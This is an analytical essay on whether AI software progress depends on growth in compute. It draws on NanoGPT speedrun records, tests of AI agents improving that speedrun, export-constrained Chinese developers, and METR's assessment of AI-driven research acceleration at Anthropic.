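In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. The model is about the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and every record run uses eight H100s. Contestants may change the model's design, the optimizer and almost everything else in the training program.

| Date | Record time |
|---|---|
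| May 2024 | 45 minutes |
| January 2025 | 3 minutes |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds |
| June 2026 | 77 seconds |

The record training time has fallen 35-fold on identical hardware, but most of that drop came in the first eight months, when contestants were mainly catching up with published research. METR staff classified the first 77 records with the help of an AI model. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries multiplied training speed by 6.7, adapted techniques by another 3, and ideas invented for the contest by another 1.6. Researchers elsewhere had developed most of the useful ideas, often with far more computing power.

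The rate since January 2025 is more informative. The record fell from 3 minutes to 77 seconds in 17 months, a 2.3-fold gain, or about 1.8-fold a year. One change during this period needed no new hardware. A training step uses 262,144 tokens, and some web pages have up to 70,000, so a single page could supply a quarter of the text in a step. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* explains that contestants began giving each GPU the beginnings of at least 16 different documents, which makes each adjustment to the model less dependent on any one page.

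Contestants also didn't need much hardware for their experiments. Two of the most prolific, who hold 25 records between them, told METR they had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on computing in total. They said contestants commonly test ideas on a single H100 or a cloud notebook and rent eight chips only for the final runs. One of the two thought the bottleneck had been ideas, not compute.

Tests in the contest also need less compute as the record falls. A full run took 6 GPU-hours at the start and takes about 10 GPU-minutes now, so the same chips can test 35 times as many ideas. Davidson relies on this effect when he argues that better software would relieve a compute bottleneck. The effect is so strong here because the contest's target is fixed, whereas AI companies keep training better models.

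Fast progress on a small model may not carry over to a large one. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to the work of Gundlach and colleagues on scale-dependent improvements, finds similar gains at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though they are slightly larger for the smaller model. Unlike the Transformer, none of the contest's inventions clearly becomes more valuable with scale, and the contest's founder has said that some are unlikely to work on larger models. But Kimi K2's developers adapted Muon, an optimizer that came from this contest, for their much larger model.

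### Does the 700-fold gain since GPT-2 include better chips?

Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. This figure is based on the same contest and excludes gains from better chips, because Whitfill, who calculated it, held the hardware fixed.

Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's estimate that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 has fallen 600-fold. Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* attributes the drop to better chips as well as better software, algorithms and data. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week, which would have cost about $43,000 at the prices of the time. Karpathy's nanochat project trained a better model in three hours on eight H100s, for about $73.

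*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that the price of computation fell about tenfold between the two kinds of chip. That leaves a gain of about 60-fold from everything else.

| What fell between 2019 and 2026 | Total | Per year | Includes better chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time on fixed hardware | 700-fold | 2.5-fold | no |
| Cost in dollars | 600-fold | 2.5-fold | yes |
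| Cost after removing cheaper hardware | 60-fold | 1.8-fold | no |
| Arithmetic, with model size and data fixed | 30-fold | 1.6-fold | no |

The 700-fold figure is much larger than the other two that exclude chips, mainly because it includes ways of doing the same arithmetic faster. Whitfill also finds that the number of operations fell only about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, or roughly 25- to 40-fold in total. Most of the remaining factor of about 20 must come from changes such as 16-bit numbers and FlashAttention, which let a program use more of the chip's capacity. Some of this gain needs a chip with fast 16-bit circuits, so it depends on both hardware and software, as 4-bit training does.

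Software has therefore improved on fixed hardware, but for small models the rate looks closer to twofold a year than to the threefold or tenfold estimated for AI as a whole. The difference may come from post-training, from improvements that help only larger models, or from errors in the higher estimates. The seven years since GPT-2 also don't show what researchers could have done without new chips, because the field that supplied the ideas had more computing power every year, even though the test hardware was fixed.

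### AI agents in the speedrun

If AI systems can do research, their performance in such a contest should show how much extra research labor can achieve on a given set of chips. In July 2026, METR published a way to measure this, called the *expenditure horizon*. It is the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. An agent would achieve more than the researchers on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

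METR estimated from interviews that people need about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, to make the speedrun 1% faster. It then had six AI models try to beat the March 2026 record. Each had five days, a budget of $10,000 and 32 H100s for experiments.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains did not appear when METR repeated the measurements. Of the two newest models, Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. METR estimates that people would have made it 4% faster for the same money. The expenditure horizons were $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5.

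These amounts depend heavily on the estimate for human work. If a 1% improvement costs $10,000 of people's time, Opus 4.8's horizon rises to $14,400, and if it costs $1,000, the horizon falls to $120. The agents also spent inefficiently, with 70 to 90% of the money going to experiments.

A lack of compute probably didn't hold the agents back, since they had far more than the human contestants usually did. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions of the program, most of them different combinations of the same few settings. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the two newest models' changes were good enough to accept but that few were very original. More chips would mostly have let these agents try more settings.

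Other tests suggest that agents can do much better with newer models and longer runs. Another track of the contest counts training steps instead of time and lets contestants change little besides the optimizer and its settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that agents running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 beat the human record on this track in May, and that Opus 4.7 cut it from 2,990 steps to 2,930. The agents needed about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours on H200 chips for this 2% gain. At $3 an hour, the chip time alone would have cost $42,000.

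A later comparison, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, covers 18 models. After 24 hours, GPT-5.5 was down to 3,234 steps, Opus 4.8 was at 3,180, and the newer Claude Fable 5 was at 3,010. After almost nine days, Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap between the starting point and the human record. Judging by the percentages, that record was about 2,600 steps by then, so people had beaten the agents' May record by a wide margin, perhaps with AI help.

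AI systems that are better at research can evidently get more out of the same kind of experiment, but developers had to train those systems first, probably with more computing power for each generation. The speedrun fixes the hardware that contestants use, but not the hardware used to train them. It is also an unusually easy setting for automated research, because a test takes minutes and produces a single number.

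In June an automated system took the speedrun record itself, cutting the time from 79.7 to 77.3 seconds, or about 3%. Wang (2026) describes this as AI improving AI. The improvement is twice what METR's best agent achieved, but it isn't clear how much computing power it took.

### Developers with fewer chips

Since 2022, the United States has restricted the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, creating something like the cap on compute that Barnett imagined. If software progress depended closely on a developer's own hardware, Chinese companies should have fallen further and further behind.

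The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI had put the gap between open-weight and closed models in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Chinese models also do well at AI research. On Prime Intellect's optimizer test, Moonshot's Kimi K3 closed about half of the gap to the human record, more than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did.

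Raschka also found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Amazon can buy as many advanced chips as it can afford, so access to chips isn't all that determines how far behind an open model is. The comparison may be unfair, though, because a company with a large cloud business has less reason to give away its best work.

Suppose the leaders' training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and their software efficiency threefold. Their effective training compute then grows 13.5-fold a year, or about 1.9-fold in three months. A company three months behind therefore has about half the leaders' effective compute. If it had only a fifth of their physical compute, its software would have to be about 2.6 times as efficient as theirs.

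Chinese engineers may have found more efficient methods, as one would expect given their shortage of chips. But distillation would give the same result, because the student model's training budget doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to Reuters, an American official said that Washington considers distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

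Followers also benefit from published ideas. Moonshot didn't have to invent the Transformer, mixture-of-experts or Muon, and it could skip many experiments that had already failed elsewhere. Leaders' own progress could therefore depend heavily on compute even if followers lag only briefly, as long as the leaders' discoveries spread quickly.

Export controls are also an unreliable guide to how much compute Chinese companies have. These companies can rent chips in foreign data centers or buy smuggled ones, and China makes its own AI chips. Their compute has very likely kept growing, but more slowly than it would have without the controls. The comparison with public models leaves out the stronger models that leading American companies keep for internal use.

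Gundlach and colleagues, by contrast, infer from their scaling experiments that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than those with little. This is compatible with Chinese companies' record if companies like Moonshot have enough compute to benefit from the same large-scale methods as the leaders. A university group with eight chips probably has too little compute to benefit from those methods.

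So a developer with restricted access to chips can stay close to the frontier while others push it forward. Answering the takeoff question would require a developer that kept pace without increasing its compute or learning from better-equipped rivals, and there is no known case.

### Companies where AI does much of the research

The contests held hardware fixed. At leading AI companies, AI systems now write most of the code and do part of the research. This comes closer to the opposite test, in which research labor grows much faster than usual. If labor is a major constraint, progress at these companies should have accelerated.

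Progress at Anthropic has apparently sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on unusually good access to internal data. METR staff worked with the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied records of test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the main calculation. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

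The result is less certain than that interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Most of the evidence comes from well-specified tasks, which companies can train for directly. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

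METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. METR also saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, a conclusion that *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlights.

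However, Anthropic's spending on compute was still growing about fourfold a year, and METR ruled out only that training compute had started growing faster. Even if progress doubled because AI added research labor, it could still depend on the usual yearly increase in chips.

Without that increase, Anthropic might still improve its models faster than it did in 2024, at least at first. If the old rate of progress is 1, the new rate is 1.9. On Ho and colleagues' scale, growth in training compute supplied a little under half of the old progress, so removing it would lower the new rate to about 1.4. This rough calculation assumes that the AI systems' contribution wouldn't shrink if they had to share a fixed number of chips with everyone else's experiments.

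METR also found that Anthropic had been cautious in its public statements about the acceleration. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said in a report in August that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. METR calculated from the private version of that report that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

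Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own work in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organizational investment, so compute was growing there too.

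In an interview published on November 29, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The October report is better evidence than the interview because it was based on a measured trend, but the two don't necessarily conflict. Things may have changed in the few weeks between them, and AI can do a large part of the work without making progress faster if the remaining human work or the chips limit the pace.

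In its July 2026 announcement of GPT-5.6, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. This figure measures resource use rather than research results. The share must have been below 1% at the start, since it can't exceed 100%. OpenAI's total compute was also growing, so the amount used this way presumably rose more than 100-fold.

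This growth suggests that OpenAI finds AI labor valuable, because the company could have used those chips for experiments. It also shows that AI labor depends on hardware. If the stock of chips were fixed, each additional AI researcher would leave less computing power for experiments until better software made up for the loss.

### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration at a 15% gain in research productivity for each point on Epoch AI's capability index. A 1% rise in software efficiency adds 0.065 points to the index, so at this threshold it makes research about 1% more productive. If r, the returns to research, is 1, that is just enough to produce the next 1% rise in efficiency.

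Cunningham and colleagues base their estimate for recent progress on Anthropic engineers' belief that Claude had made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown any benefit from AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. To meet the threshold, the engineers would have had to become about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate.

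METR's assessment, published two months later, provides a rough check that doesn't depend on engineers' opinions. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration from 1 to 1.9, it added about 0.7 to the rate of progress. Software supplied a little over half of the earlier progress, so it would now be improving about 2.3 times as fast. That would take 2.3 times as much research effort, or about four times as much if researchers get in one another's way as much as in the growth law with λ at 0.6. Spread over 16 points, the increase in effort is 5 to 9% per point, which is still below the threshold.

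However, this average could hide a recent rise. If all of a fourfold gain in research effort had come during the latest ten points, the gain would be about 15% per point, which is at the threshold. AI systems have also improved at tasks that matter more than writing code. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions about what to do next in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Better decisions like these could directly reduce the number of experiments needed.

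The threshold is also uncertain. It assumes that software efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which makes r equal to 1. If software improves tenfold a year, as Ho thinks, r is about 2 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so the 9% in the original estimate would exceed it. But if OpenAI's 100-fold increase means that research effort now grows much faster than threefold a year, r is lower and the threshold is higher. The threshold also assumes that software efficiency and training compute are interchangeable, which is false if the best methods need larger training runs to work well.

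METR's findings make a strong feedback loop more plausible but don't show that the loop could sustain itself on fixed chips. Whether it could sustain itself depends more on the rate of software progress than on whether Anthropic's speed-up is 1.5 or 2.5.

### What a slowdown in compute could reveal

Compute can't grow fourfold or fivefold a year forever, because spending would eventually exceed what companies and economies can afford. A slowdown would be a good natural experiment on whether software progress needs hardware growth, especially if AI research labor kept growing.

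In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) calculated what would happen to METR's *time horizon* if compute were the only input that mattered. The time horizon is the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. From 2019 to 2025, the length of tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months.

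In their model, time horizons depend on software efficiency multiplied by training compute, and experiment compute is the only input to research. Once growth is steady, this gives:

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of T + r × growth of E)

T is training compute and E is experiment compute. γ measures how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute. If T and E always grow at the same rate, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. Halving compute's growth rate would therefore lengthen the horizon's doubling time from seven months to fourteen.

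Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which compute keeps growing at a similar rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. Under that projection, AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that can complete them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend implies, because more of the progress toward it would happen after the slowdown.

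The model rules out a software-only takeoff by assumption, as the paper states, because neither human nor AI labor can speed up research in it. An appendix adds labor to the model, and the result is roughly the same if the number of researchers also grows more slowly. That could happen with human staff when funding is limited, but it is less likely with AI researchers, who become cheaper as software improves.

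Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model by comparing language models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Time horizons rose with training compute at similar rates in both families. This supports the assumption that γ is constant, but they acknowledge that the same result could follow from models in which labor matters.

METR's later findings count against the assumption that compute is the only input. Under that assumption, capabilities at Anthropic could speed up only if its compute had started growing faster, and METR is confident that training compute doesn't explain the speedup. Experiment compute still might, since the published conclusion is about training compute and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. But the simplest reading is that labor matters too, in which case the projected delays are too long if AI labor keeps growing.

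### Experiments that would separate the two

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers can learn little more from statistics about past progress and should run experiments. One such experiment would measure how much software progress comes from data, which Patel and Han have since done for small models and public text.

Another proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much progress they make. Random assignment matters because the best researchers otherwise tend to work where there are the most chips. A third proposal is to test how reliably methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, researchers could make most of their discoveries with little compute. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that confirming this at the frontier would require a frontier-sized training run, which few organizations can afford.

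Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies vary research labor as well as compute. Since assigning staff at random is expensive, a company could use AI agents instead. They also propose surveying research managers, which would be much cheaper, about how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey would help show how much each input matters now, but it could hardly detect a ceiling on progress. In the CES function with equal weights, doubling labor at fixed compute makes research 1.41 times as fast if ρ is 0 and 1.38 times as fast if ρ is −0.4, a difference no manager could notice. With 100 times as much labor, research would be 10 times as fast if ρ is 0 but only 3.9 times as fast if ρ is −0.4.

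A company could produce a difference that large with AI agents by giving several teams the same chips for experiments and varying the number of agents per team from one to a hundred. It would count the computation used to run the agents separately. The experiments would have to be much larger than a two-minute speedrun, because agents running such small experiments would rarely have to wait for chips.
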